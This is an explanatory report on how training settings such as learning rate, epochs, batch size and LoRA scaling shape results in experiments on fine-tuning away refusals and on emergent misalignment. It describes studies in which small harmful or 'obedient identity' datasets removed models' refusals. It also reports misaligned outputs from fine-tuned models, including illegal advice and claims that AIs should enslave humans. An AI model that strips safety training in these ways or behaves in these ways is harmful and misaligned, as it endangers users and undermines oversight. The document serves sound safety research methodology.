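# How learning rate, epochs and batch size change the results of harmful fine-tuning and emergent misalignment experiments

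## Fine-tuning, safety training and the settings of a training run

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one task or style of answer. Companies and researchers routinely fine-tune models, either by downloading openly available weights or through paid services such as OpenAI's. Fine-tuning can also undo safe behaviour that the developer trained into the model. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model misbehave on subjects the examples didn't cover, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Experiments on either effect usually produce a percentage, such as the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. That percentage depends on both the training examples and a few numbers the experimenter picks before the run, chiefly the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size.

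### Safety training and fine-tuning

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so developers train it further. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) names the two most common methods: instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which updates the model using people's preferences between answers. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful instructions. It works by changing the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so anyone who can change the weights can also change the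 refusals.

Each fine-tuning example consists of a user message *u*, often a system prompt *s* (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and a target response *a*. If θ stands for the starting weights and Δθ for the change, fine-tuning looks for the change that does the following:

minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The sum is the training loss, which is small when the model gives the target responses a high probability. The formula has no term for refusals or for behaviour on prompts outside the training set. A large model can usually fit the same examples through many different changes to its weights, and which of these changes a run produces depends partly on how the run proceeds.

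In full-weight fine-tuning, Δθ can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, the adapter is the product of a *d* × *r* matrix and an *r* × *k* matrix, where the rank *r* is small. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A constant, alpha, scales the adapter's contribution.

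### Harmful fine-tuning, benign fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning uses data meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The examples may pair harmful requests with compliant answers, or contain nothing toxic and simply train the model to obey. Qi and colleagues used 100 examples or fewer to remove most refusals from two safety-trained models. They also found that benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary data with no harmful intent, weakens refusals too, though less. The term safety erosion covers the loss of refusals in both cases.

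Emergent misalignment differs from harmful fine-tuning in its training data and in the behavior it produces. The model is trained on bad answers to harmless requests, all on one narrow subject, and the test questions are harmless too. A model without refusals will help with a crime when asked, whereas an emergently misaligned model may suggest violence to a person who only said they were bored.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned to drop their refusals. The insecure-code models still refused most explicit harmful requests but misbehaved across unrelated subjects. The models trained to drop their refusals complied with harmful requests but showed no comparable misbehaviour elsewhere. According to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature*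 released with the article, one referee doubted that the effect was new, arguing that earlier work had already traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations, so its loss through narrow training was unsurprising. The team replied that refusals guard against misuse by people, whereas its own models gave harmful answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful. The comparison supports the team's reply, and the two effects need to be measured separately.

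### The original emergent misalignment experiment

The team first reported the effect in a preprint in February 2025 and published the *Nature* article in January 2026. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the response contains only code, which has a security vulnerability. On held-out tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But its replies to harmless questions also included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

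Betley and colleagues trained control models to find out what in the data was responsible. They trained one set on secure code in a closely matched setup. They trained another on the same insecure code, but rewrote the user messages so that the user openly asks for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. The models trained to drop their refusals served as a further control. None of these models showed similar misbehaviour. The control with rewritten user messages is the most informative, because the code in the responses is identical and only the apparent reason for writing it has changed. The team hypothesises that the model learns the intent implied by the examples and applies it to other subjects.

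On eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. Betley and colleagues chose those eight after seeing results, because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on the 48 pre-registered questions. The model matters at least as much as the questions. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker recent models, but GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers close to 50% of the time.

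A referee was concerned about the gap between 20% and 6%, asked for a larger question set, and noted that every model except GPT-4o stayed around 3% or less on the pre-registered questions. The team responded with much higher figures for GPT-4.1 and added that "the exact quantification of the effect is not that important", since it varies with the model and the evaluation prompt. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that emergent misalignment exists, but whether one dataset is worse than another, or whether a defence has halved the effect, depends on the effect's size.

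### Learning rate, batch size, epochs and steps

A training run changes the weights in many small updates, called steps. At each step the software takes a handful of examples, computes the loss on them, and works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and steepness in which the loss rises. It then moves the weights the other way. In the simplest form:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

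The learning rate is a number that scales how far each training step moves the model's weights. Most runs use an optimiser, such as AdamW, that rescales the gradient before applying the learning rate, but the learning rate still controls the size of the step. It often changes during a run according to a learning-rate schedule, which typically raises it at the start and lowers it towards the end.

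The batch size is the number of examples behind one update. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the reference page for the company's fine-tuning service, describes the trade-off: with a larger batch, updates come less often but vary less. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. From these follows the number of steps:

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

One epoch over 5,400 examples takes 43 steps at batch size 128, counting the last, incomplete batch, and 1,350 steps at batch size 4. The model sees every example exactly once in both runs, but the run with batch size 4 updates the weights about 31 times as often, and each update is noisier because it uses only four examples.

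The numbers in this example are close to those of real experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein trained a range of open-weight models on 5,400 insecure-code examples at batch size 128, for 43 steps. The original GPT-4o run used 6,000 examples at batch size 4, which comes to 1,500 steps. Both trained for one epoch on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein also matched the earlier work's LoRA rank (32) and alpha (64), so a reader who checked only the epochs and adapter settings would think the two setups were nearly identical.

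Settings like these, which the experimenter chooses and training does not change, are called hyperparameters. A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in one or more hyperparameters. Commercial services may let the experimenter set only some hyperparameters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, they could control only the number of epochs. OpenAI's page now lists the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate, each with the default "auto", which leaves the value to the company. The learning rate appears only as a multiplier on a base value chosen by OpenAI, so a paper that reports "multiplier 2" does not give the absolute rate.

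The result of a training run also depends partly on chance, because the order of the examples and the starting values of a LoRA adapter are usually random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. According to Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job*, the same seed with the same settings should produce the same result, with rare exceptions. Changing only the seed gives a different model and, in emergent misalignment experiments, sometimes a markedly different rate of misalignment.

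### How experimenters score the outcome

Nearly all of these studies use a second language model as judge, because reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical. To measure loss of refusals, Qi and colleagues assembled 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the policy, the instruction, the answer and a rubric, and had it score each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that score 5. Many other papers report a similar figure as the attack success rate, but use their own instructions, judge and cut-off. Because only a score of 5 counts towards the harmfulness rate, the rate doesn't change when fine-tuning moves answers from 2 to 4, even though those answers are clearly worse.

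Emergent misalignment needs a different procedure because there is no harmful request to fulfil. Betley and colleagues questioned the model at temperature 1, so the same question could yield different answers. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they discarded answers with coherence below 50 and counted those with alignment below 30 as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that are misaligned.

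The coherence filter excludes incoherent answers because a model that produces gibberish hasn't acquired bad values. But this means that the training settings can affect how many answers count toward the misalignment rate. Suppose a run with mild settings leaves 900 of 1,000 answers coherent, and 180 of those are misaligned. A run with harsher settings damages the model's language, so that only 300 of 1,000 answers are coherent, and 60 of those are misaligned. Both runs have a misalignment rate of 20%, although the first model gave three times as many misaligned answers. Reporting the rate without the share of coherent answers can hide the damage to a model's language.

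Schreiber and Goldstein used a different measure. They had each model complete 240 unfinished sentences three times each, had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10, and compared the model trained on insecure code with an otherwise identical model trained on secure code. They counted only a statistically significant difference between the two as emergent misalignment. Unlike a plain misalignment rate, this comparison controls for the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes. But the result is a difference in points, which can't be compared directly with a rate such as 20%. Judges' scores are also noisy, as Betley and colleagues acknowledged to their referees.

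### What belongs to the data and what to the settings

Soon after the preprint, two of its authors published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of follow-up ideas, on behalf of the whole team. One entry is "Try different hyperparameters". The team had trained the OpenAI models with only one combination of settings, which was one epoch, the default batch size of 4 and the default learning-rate multiplier of 2. For open-weight models, the list also suggests varying the LoRA rank and trying full-weight training, since all the team's open models had used LoRA. They also warned that OpenAI might change its service internally at any time, so a later run at "default settings" might not repeat the earlier one. The *Nature* article adds a short test of training past one epoch, but no sweep over learning rate or batch size.

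Holding the settings fixed is a sound way to compare datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) generally uses one configuration across three models, and the same split of examples for the aligned and misaligned versions of each dataset, so that only the responses differ. If only one version produces misalignment, the data must be responsible. The controls in the original experiment work the same way, which is why the basic finding doesn't depend on any particular learning rate.

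Such a design doesn't show whether the gap would be as wide, or would appear at all, at another learning rate or after fewer steps. Comparing figures across papers is harder still. Betley and colleagues cite misalignment rates of up to 40% from another team's datasets of bad medical, financial and sports advice, twice their own 20% for insecure code in GPT-4o. The advice data may well cause more misalignment, but the models also differed, and without matched training runs nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the advice.

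*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies training dynamics, the starting model and the data as separate influences. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the most to the training settings, calling emergent misalignment "an avoidable training artifact". If this means that the data hardly matter, it is hard to reconcile with the original controls, in which training on secure code did not produce the effect. But it is compatible with them if the data determine what kind of misbehaviour a model can learn, while the learning rate and number of steps determine how much of it has appeared by the time training stops.

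## How learning rate, epochs and batch size set the size of the change to a model

The learning rate, number of epochs and batch size affect how far training moves the weights from their starting values. A short calculation gives an approximate upper limit on that distance. Researchers disagree about why this movement makes a model less safe, so they expect different results from a sweep of these settings.

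### How far the weights can move

In symbols, the simple update rule from the previous section, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights θ at step *t* as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate and gₜ is the average gradient over the batch. Under SGD, a weight with a gradient of 0.5 moves ten times as far as one with a gradient of 0.05. The distance therefore depends on the gradients as much as on the learning rate, and the gradients change with the data and how well the model already fits that data.

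AdamW takes its rescaling of the gradient from an earlier optimiser, Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an update that cancels the scale of the gradient. For every weight, the optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient (m) and another of the squared gradient (v):

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for this (the corrected values are m̂ and v̂) and then moves the weight:

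θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The suggested defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight's gradient is 0.5 at every step. Then m̂ is 0.5, √v̂ is also 0.5, and the weight moves by exactly η. If the gradient is 0.005 at every step, the ratio is still 1 and the weight still moves by η. When the gradient varies, the ratio is usually smaller than 1. Each step therefore moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, and over a run of T steps the steps add up to:

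|θ_T − θ₀| ≲ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T = average learning rate × T

Substituting the formula for the number of steps brings in the other settings:

largest movement of a weight ≈ average learning rate × examples × epochs ÷ batch size

This limit doubles if the learning rate or the number of epochs doubles, or if the batch size halves. At equal learning rates, the limits for the two insecure-code setups compared earlier would differ by a factor of about 35.

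Weights often move far less than the limit, because successive updates partly cancel. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ stays near zero while √v̂ does not, so the steps shrink. Kingma and Ba call m̂/√v̂ a signal-to-noise ratio and note that it typically falls as training approaches an optimum. For example, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ can move a weight by about 0.01 if every gradient has the same sign. If the gradients are pure noise, the weight's typical distance from its starting value grows with the square root of the number of steps, and reaches only about 0.0003.

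The change to a weight can also exceed the limit. If a weight's gradient was zero at every earlier step, its first nonzero gradient can move it by up to η(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and the formula doesn't include this. Both effects are small compared with the cancelling of noisy updates, which depends heavily on the batch size.

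### Changing the batch size

A smaller batch gives more steps per epoch but noisier gradients. The noise in a gradient averaged over *b* examples is proportional to 1/√b, so a batch of 4 has about 5.7 times as much noise as a batch of 128.

Two rules say how to adjust the learning rate so that a run with a different batch size ends up in a similar place. For SGD, the linear rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. For Adam, the square-root rule multiplies it by the square root of that factor. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the second rule by approximating training as a continuous random process. A simplified case, in which the true gradient ḡ stays constant and the noise has size σ, shows where both rules come from. After *k* steps, the steady and random parts of the movement are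 roughly:

- SGD: steady part kηḡ, random part ησ√k
- Adam, when noise is much larger than the true gradient: steady part kηḡ/σ, random part η√k

Doubling the batch size halves *k* and divides σ by √2. To restore both parts to their old values, η must then be doubled under SGD but only multiplied by √2 under Adam, because Adam already divides the gradient by the noise. Going from a batch size of 4 to 128 would therefore require a learning rate 32 times as high under SGD but only 5.7 times as high under Adam.

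By the same formulas, halving the batch size under Adam at a fixed learning rate increases both parts of the movement by a factor of about 1.4. If the gradients have little noise, the factor is closer to the 2 given by the upper limit. A comparison of batch sizes at a fixed learning rate is therefore also a comparison of different amounts of movement, which may explain any difference in harmfulness.

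The square-root rule applies only when the noise is large relative to the gradient, and Malladi and colleagues show that the kind of approximation it relies on does not exist when the noise is much smaller. Their full rule also adjusts Adam's other settings, so rescaling only the learning rate applies just part of it. They validated the full rule on standard vision and language tasks. It is a sensible starting point for matching safety experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that two runs match, because runs that make equal progress on such tasks may still lose refusals to different degrees.

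### Why learning rates do not carry over to LoRA

In LoRA, the optimiser moves the entries of the adapter, and the change to the model's own weight matrix W follows indirectly:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

Here B and A are the adapter's two matrices, *r* is its rank and α is its alpha setting. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. After one Adam step, each entry of B has moved by about the learning rate η, and the change to W is (α/r) times the change in B times A. Doubling either the learning rate or α/r therefore doubles this first change. With rank 32 and alpha 64, α/r is 2. Lowering alpha to 16 reduces α/r to 0.5, which makes the first change a quarter as large at the same learning rate.

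*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that this swap can be exact. With ε set to zero, halving α and doubling the learning rate for B leaves the entire run unchanged, provided the learning rate for A stays the same. Most experiments use one learning rate for both matrices, so the swap also makes A change twice as fast, and the runs start alike but gradually diverge.

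Dividing by the rank keeps the best learning rate nearly the same across ranks. The product BA is a sum of *r* simple terms that all have the same expected first update, and dividing by *r* turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of 2 between rank 4 and rank 512. Some software divides by √r instead. An adapter with rank 32 and alpha 64 then has a multiplier of about 11.3 instead of 2, so if a paper reports the rank and alpha but not the form of scaling, the multiplier is uncertain by a factor of about 5.7.

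The best learning rate for LoRA is much higher than for full-weight training. Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models on an instruction-following dataset and fitted a ratio of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 steps, they found preliminary evidence of a ratio nearer 15. A higher ratio for short runs is consistent with LoRA's effective learning rate rising during training, even when the nominal rate is constant. Early in a run, the adapter matrix B is close to zero, so changes to matrix A have almost no effect on the model. Changes to A have more effect as B grows.

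Part of the difference comes from how Adam's steps combine. In full-weight training, each output of a layer with *n* inputs is a sum of *n* terms. If Adam shifts every weight by about the learning rate η, the output can shift by about nη, so wider models need a learning rate proportional to 1/n. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives a rate proportional to 1/√n for LoRA with the usual starting values and the update divided by *r*. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full-weight rate would then grow with width, doubling whenever the width quadruples. Thinking Machines found no such growth in its fit and says it lacks an adequate theoretical explanation for the constant ratio.

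The ratio also depends on how the adapter is initialized. When Chen and colleagues initialized B with random numbers and A with zeros, and dropped the division by rank, the best LoRA learning rate for a small Llama model matched the best full-weight rate. The rule that LoRA needs a rate ten times higher therefore fits the common defaults but not every LoRA setup.

According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their full-weight learning rate by mistake when they switch their code to LoRA. In a safety experiment, this mistake could make LoRA look safer than full-weight training only because the adapter learned less. Using the same batch size for both methods does not remove the problem, because Thinking Machines found on a 10,000-example reasoning dataset that large batches raised LoRA's final loss more than full-weight training's, whatever the rank.

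### Learning-rate schedules

With a schedule, the limit on how far the weights can move depends on the average learning rate. A rate that falls linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero has the same limit as a constant rate of 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ over the same number of steps. If a paper gives only the peak rate, a reader's estimate of the limit could be off by a factor of 2.

The two runs have the same average learning rate but differ partway through. After a fraction *x* of the run, the decaying schedule has used 2x − x² of its total. Halfway through, it has used 75%, while the constant rate has used 50%. This difference matters most when someone treats a checkpoint from a long run as a finished short run. The table compares a one-epoch run with a three-epoch run, both decaying from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero, with N steps per epoch.

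| Part of training | Learning rate, start to end (× 10⁻⁵) | Sum of learning rates (× 10⁻⁵ × N) |
|---|---|---|
| One-epoch run | 7.5 to 0 | 3.75 |
| Three-epoch run, epoch 1 | 7.5 to 5.0 | 6.25 |
| Three-epoch run, epoch 2 | 5.0 to 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Three-epoch run, epoch 3 | 2.5 to 0 | 1.25 |

By the end of epoch 1, the one-epoch and three-epoch runs have both trained on every example once. But the limit on how far the model can have moved is 67% higher in the three-epoch run, and its learning rate is still 5 × 10⁻⁵. The one-epoch run has finished with shrinking steps, which average out some of the noise from individual batches. The two models can therefore differ in how far they have moved and how much of that noise remains. These differences can affect comparisons between one-epoch results and longer runs, which *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) makes.

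In the last row of the table, epoch 3 accounts for only 11% of the summed learning rate, so misalignment may stop rising in that epoch only because the weights have almost stopped moving. An experimenter can check this by repeating the run with a constant learning rate.

### Why movement costs safety

The limit on movement applies to each weight separately, regardless of direction. Two runs can move the weights the same distance but produce one safe model and one unsafe model. Explanations for this differ mainly in how much they attribute to distance versus direction.

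In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open-weight chat models and tested each changed model on 80 harmful requests. The harmfulness rate stayed flat for small changes, a region they call the "safety basin", and then rose almost all at once. The models' general abilities, however, declined gradually from the start.

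They also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. The checkpoints moved steadily away from the original model and eventually left the basin. If this distance determines how harmful the model becomes, a sweep should show no harm at low learning rates or few steps, then a sudden rise, then a plateau once the model complies with nearly every harmful request.

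Another result from Peng and colleagues shows that distance alone doesn't determine whether a model stays safe. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones and trained for ten epochs, LLaMA2's harmfulness rate stayed below 1%. The model remained in the safety basin despite training on twice the examples for twice the epochs. The basin measurements also don't show where the edge lies for a given dataset, because the team took them along random directions, which they note are nearly at right angles to the path that training takes.

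**Conflicting gradients.** Another explanation starts from the effect of a single step. Let L_s be the loss on safe refusals, g_s its gradient, and g_u the gradient of the new task. After one SGD step on the task, the loss on refusals is approximately:

L_s(θ − η g_u) ≈ L_s(θ) − η g_s · g_u

If the task gradient and the safety gradient point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and a training step raises the loss on refusals in proportion to the learning rate. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that safety gradients lie in a few directions and often oppose task gradients. The effects of many small conflicts should add up, so that the loss rises smoothly with the learning rate and the number of steps, with no threshold.

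Their measurements with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct partly fit this. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after 5 epochs on maths problems, 9.4% after 10 and 14.5% after 20. This gradual rise is hard to reconcile with a region that is flat inside and has a sharp edge. On 100 harmful examples, the rate was 95.5% after 5 epochs and reached 100% by epoch 20. Because the rate had little room left to rise after 5 epochs, a sweep that began there would make the number of epochs seem to barely matter for harmful data.

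The formula describes one small step, and the gradients change during training, so it can't predict the shape of a whole run by itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also challenges a narrower version of the account, in which a few unusual examples produce the conflicting gradients. Its experiments indicate that such examples are enough to break safety but aren't necessary. It proposes instead that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harmful requests intact but disrupts the late layers that turn it into a refusal. The experimental result is less relevant to the version by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, which concerns the gradients of whole tasks.

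In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work paid too much attention to the size of the change in a model's weights and too little to its direction. They fine-tuned a model on harmful data and defined the "danger direction" as the resulting change in its weights. Moving a model's weights directly along this direction made the model less safe, which supports their choice. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and measured step by step how far its weights had moved in the danger direction.

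Early in the run, movement along the danger direction rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Later the movement slowed, but the score fell sharply to below 1.0. This again implies a threshold in a sweep, but one that depends on movement in a particular direction, so two datasets could have very different thresholds at the same learning rate and number of steps. The account doesn't explain why ordinary instructions push a model along the danger direction. It is also hard to reconcile with conflicting gradients. Wang and colleagues also defined a safety direction, from training on preferences for safe answers, and found almost no movement along it either way. If the gradients conflicted, one might expect the model to move backwards along it. But Zhang, Ma and colleagues define safety directions by gradients, so the two findings don't directly contradict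 each other.

**Curvature.** Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation for why a benign task can damage safety even if its gradient initially avoids the sensitive directions. For small changes Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately:

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's answers to safety-related prompts. Its values are high for a few sensitive directions and close to zero for most others. If the task gradient points partly along a sensitive direction, the weights move in that direction in proportion to training time τ, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The loss of safety then grows as τ².

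If the task gradient starts out at right angles to the sensitive directions, the first-order effect vanishes. But the gradient turns as the weights move, because the task's own loss surface is curved. With g as the task gradient and ∇g as its rate of change, the movement is:

θ(τ) − θ(0) ≈ −τ g + (τ²/2) ∇g g

The second term can point into the sensitive directions even when the first does not. Movement in those directions then grows as τ², and the loss of safety grows at least as fast as τ⁴. Doubling the learning rate would multiply early damage by about 16, compared with 4 when the gradient points along a sensitive direction from the start. On a coarse sweep, a smooth curve this steep looks much like a threshold, so an experimenter needs closely spaced learning rates around the rise to tell the two apart.

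The result holds only early in training and under strong assumptions. It describes plain gradient descent with very small steps, not Adam, and it leaves out batch noise, so batch size matters only through the number of steps. It also concerns changes in the probabilities of answers, which do not necessarily translate directly into a harmfulness rate. Springer and colleagues' experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. A score for how far an update overlaps with those directions separated most harmful datasets from benign ones under full-weight training, but it did not work clearly for LoRA. Neither experiment tested the fourth-power growth.

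Springer and colleagues also present their theory as an explanation of emergent misalignment, and their datasets included bad medical and financial advice. However, they scored the resulting models on 520 explicitly harmful requests, which measures the loss of refusals. Explaining emergent misalignment also requires explaining why bad advice on one subject affects answers on others. One proposal is that models learn broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment.

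## Tests that vary one setting: loss of refusals after harmful and benign fine-tuning

The simplest way to measure the effect of a training setting is to change only that setting. Qi and colleagues did this in 2023 to study how models lose their refusals, and several later teams built on their set-up. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Llama, they trained all the weights and chose every setting themselves.

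### Harmful examples and the number of epochs

In the main harmful fine-tuning experiment, the team took 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers from a dataset that Anthropic collected by probing models for weaknesses. They trained each model on these for five epochs, with a batch size of 10 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Llama. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% with 10 examples, 87.0% with 50 and 91.8% with 100. Llama's rose from 0.3% to 50.0%, 80.3% and 80.0%, respectively.

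Adding examples also adds steps when the epochs and batch size stay fixed. Llama took 5 steps with 10 examples, 25 with 50 and 50 with 100. Its jump from 50.0% to 80.3% between 10 and 50 examples could come from the greater variety of examples or from five times as many steps. Training on the same 10 examples for 25 epochs would help separate these explanations, because it gives 25 steps without new data.

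Qi and colleagues then varied the number of epochs with the 100 harmful examples and found that it had little effect on the harmfulness rate. The rate had probably saturated, as in the similar experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues, where Llama's rate stopped rising somewhere between 25 and 50 steps.

Llama's rate levelled off at about 80%, but some of the remaining answers were partly compliant rather than refusals. The average harmfulness score was 4.54 out of 5. If 80% of the answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 2.7, whereas a plain refusal scores 1.

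In another experiment, called identity shifting, the team wrote 10 short conversations with no toxic content and used them to train the model to adopt a new, fully obedient identity. The results started further from the maximum, and the number of epochs now made a large difference, at least for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Harmfulness rate | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
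| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo looks far more resistant to this data than Llama after three epochs, but less resistant after ten. The table can't show which model is more robust, because OpenAI's service set GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate and batch size, and the team couldn't see or match them. Llama took one step per epoch because all 10 examples fit in one batch. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have taken more or fewer steps, at a higher or lower learning rate.

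Llama's fall from 72.1% to 68.2% is a difference of 13 of the 330 test instructions, which is too few to establish a decline from one run at each setting. The average score also fell, from 4.27 to 4.15, or by about 40 points in total across the 330 answers. If only those 13 answers changed, each lost about 3 points and ended near 2, which would suggest refusals or failed answers rather than harmful answers with less detail. This is weak evidence because other scores probably changed too.

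### Ordinary instruction data

For benign fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues used Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model, and Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions and answers written by Databricks employees. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching a language model to discuss images. The Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings of one epoch, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

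Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly and from 0% to 18.8% after LLaVA-Instruct. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. The starting values differ slightly between datasets because the team used each dataset's own system prompt in training and testing.

The limit on weight movement from the previous section allows a comparison between these runs and the harmful ones. After filtering, Alpaca holds about 50,000 examples, so one epoch at batch size 128 takes about 390 steps. With a constant learning rate, no weight could move much further than 0.0078. The limit for the run on 10 harmful examples is 0.00025 (5 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵). The Alpaca run could move the weights about 31 times as far, yet its harmfulness rate was 16.1%, compared with 50.0% for the harmful run. When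 datasets differ this much, the content of the examples matters far more than the amount of training, so the effects of training settings are easier to interpret within one dataset.

When fine-tuning on Alpaca, the team tried a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama more harmful. The team suggested that larger and less stable updates push the model further from its safety training. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since raising the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ multiplies the movement limit by 2.5, and cutting the batch size from 128 to 16 gives eight times as many steps. Under the rough rules for Adam, the smaller batch should multiply actual movement by between 2.8 and 8, depending on how noisy the gradients are. The team didn't lower the learning rate to compensate, so this extra movement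 alone may explain the effect of small batches.

More epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate. This is harder to explain than the flat result with 100 harmful examples, because a rate of 16.1% leaves plenty of room to rise. Qi and colleagues thought overfitting was the likely cause, because after many passes over the same data the model may give worse answers to all requests, including harmful ones.

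### Why the tests disagree about epochs

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found the opposite pattern when they trained the same Llama model on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems, and tracked it from one to six epochs. Its maths accuracy and harmfulness rate both generally rose with longer training. This agrees with the maths experiment by Zhang, Ma and colleagues described in the previous section, in which the harmfulness rate of a later Llama model kept rising up to 20 epochs.

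Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Epochs are a poor unit for comparing datasets, since one epoch meant a single step for Llama on the identity-shifting data and about 390 steps on Alpaca. If most of the loss of refusals happens within the first few hundred steps, it could have happened on Alpaca before the first epoch ended. But dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's harmfulness rate still rose after the first epoch on GSM8K, which also has more than 7,000 training problems.

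Saturation doesn't explain the Alpaca results either, unless the harmfulness rate can level off well below 100%. It might, if ordinary data weaken refusals only for some kinds of request. Qi and colleagues found that requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than others after benign fine-tuning. A model could lose its refusals in those categories during the first epoch and keep them elsewhere. Harmfulness rates for each category at each epoch would show whether this happens.

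The same effect could show up with one set of test requests and be almost invisible with another. Lyu and colleagues used the 520 direct requests in AdvBench, a common benchmark, and built a second set of 400, DirectHarm4, from four categories in which fine-tuned models tend to comply. After six epochs of training on maths, Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench and from 2.75% to 11.00% on DirectHarm4. An experiment that varied the number of epochs and tested only on AdvBench would have found almost no change.

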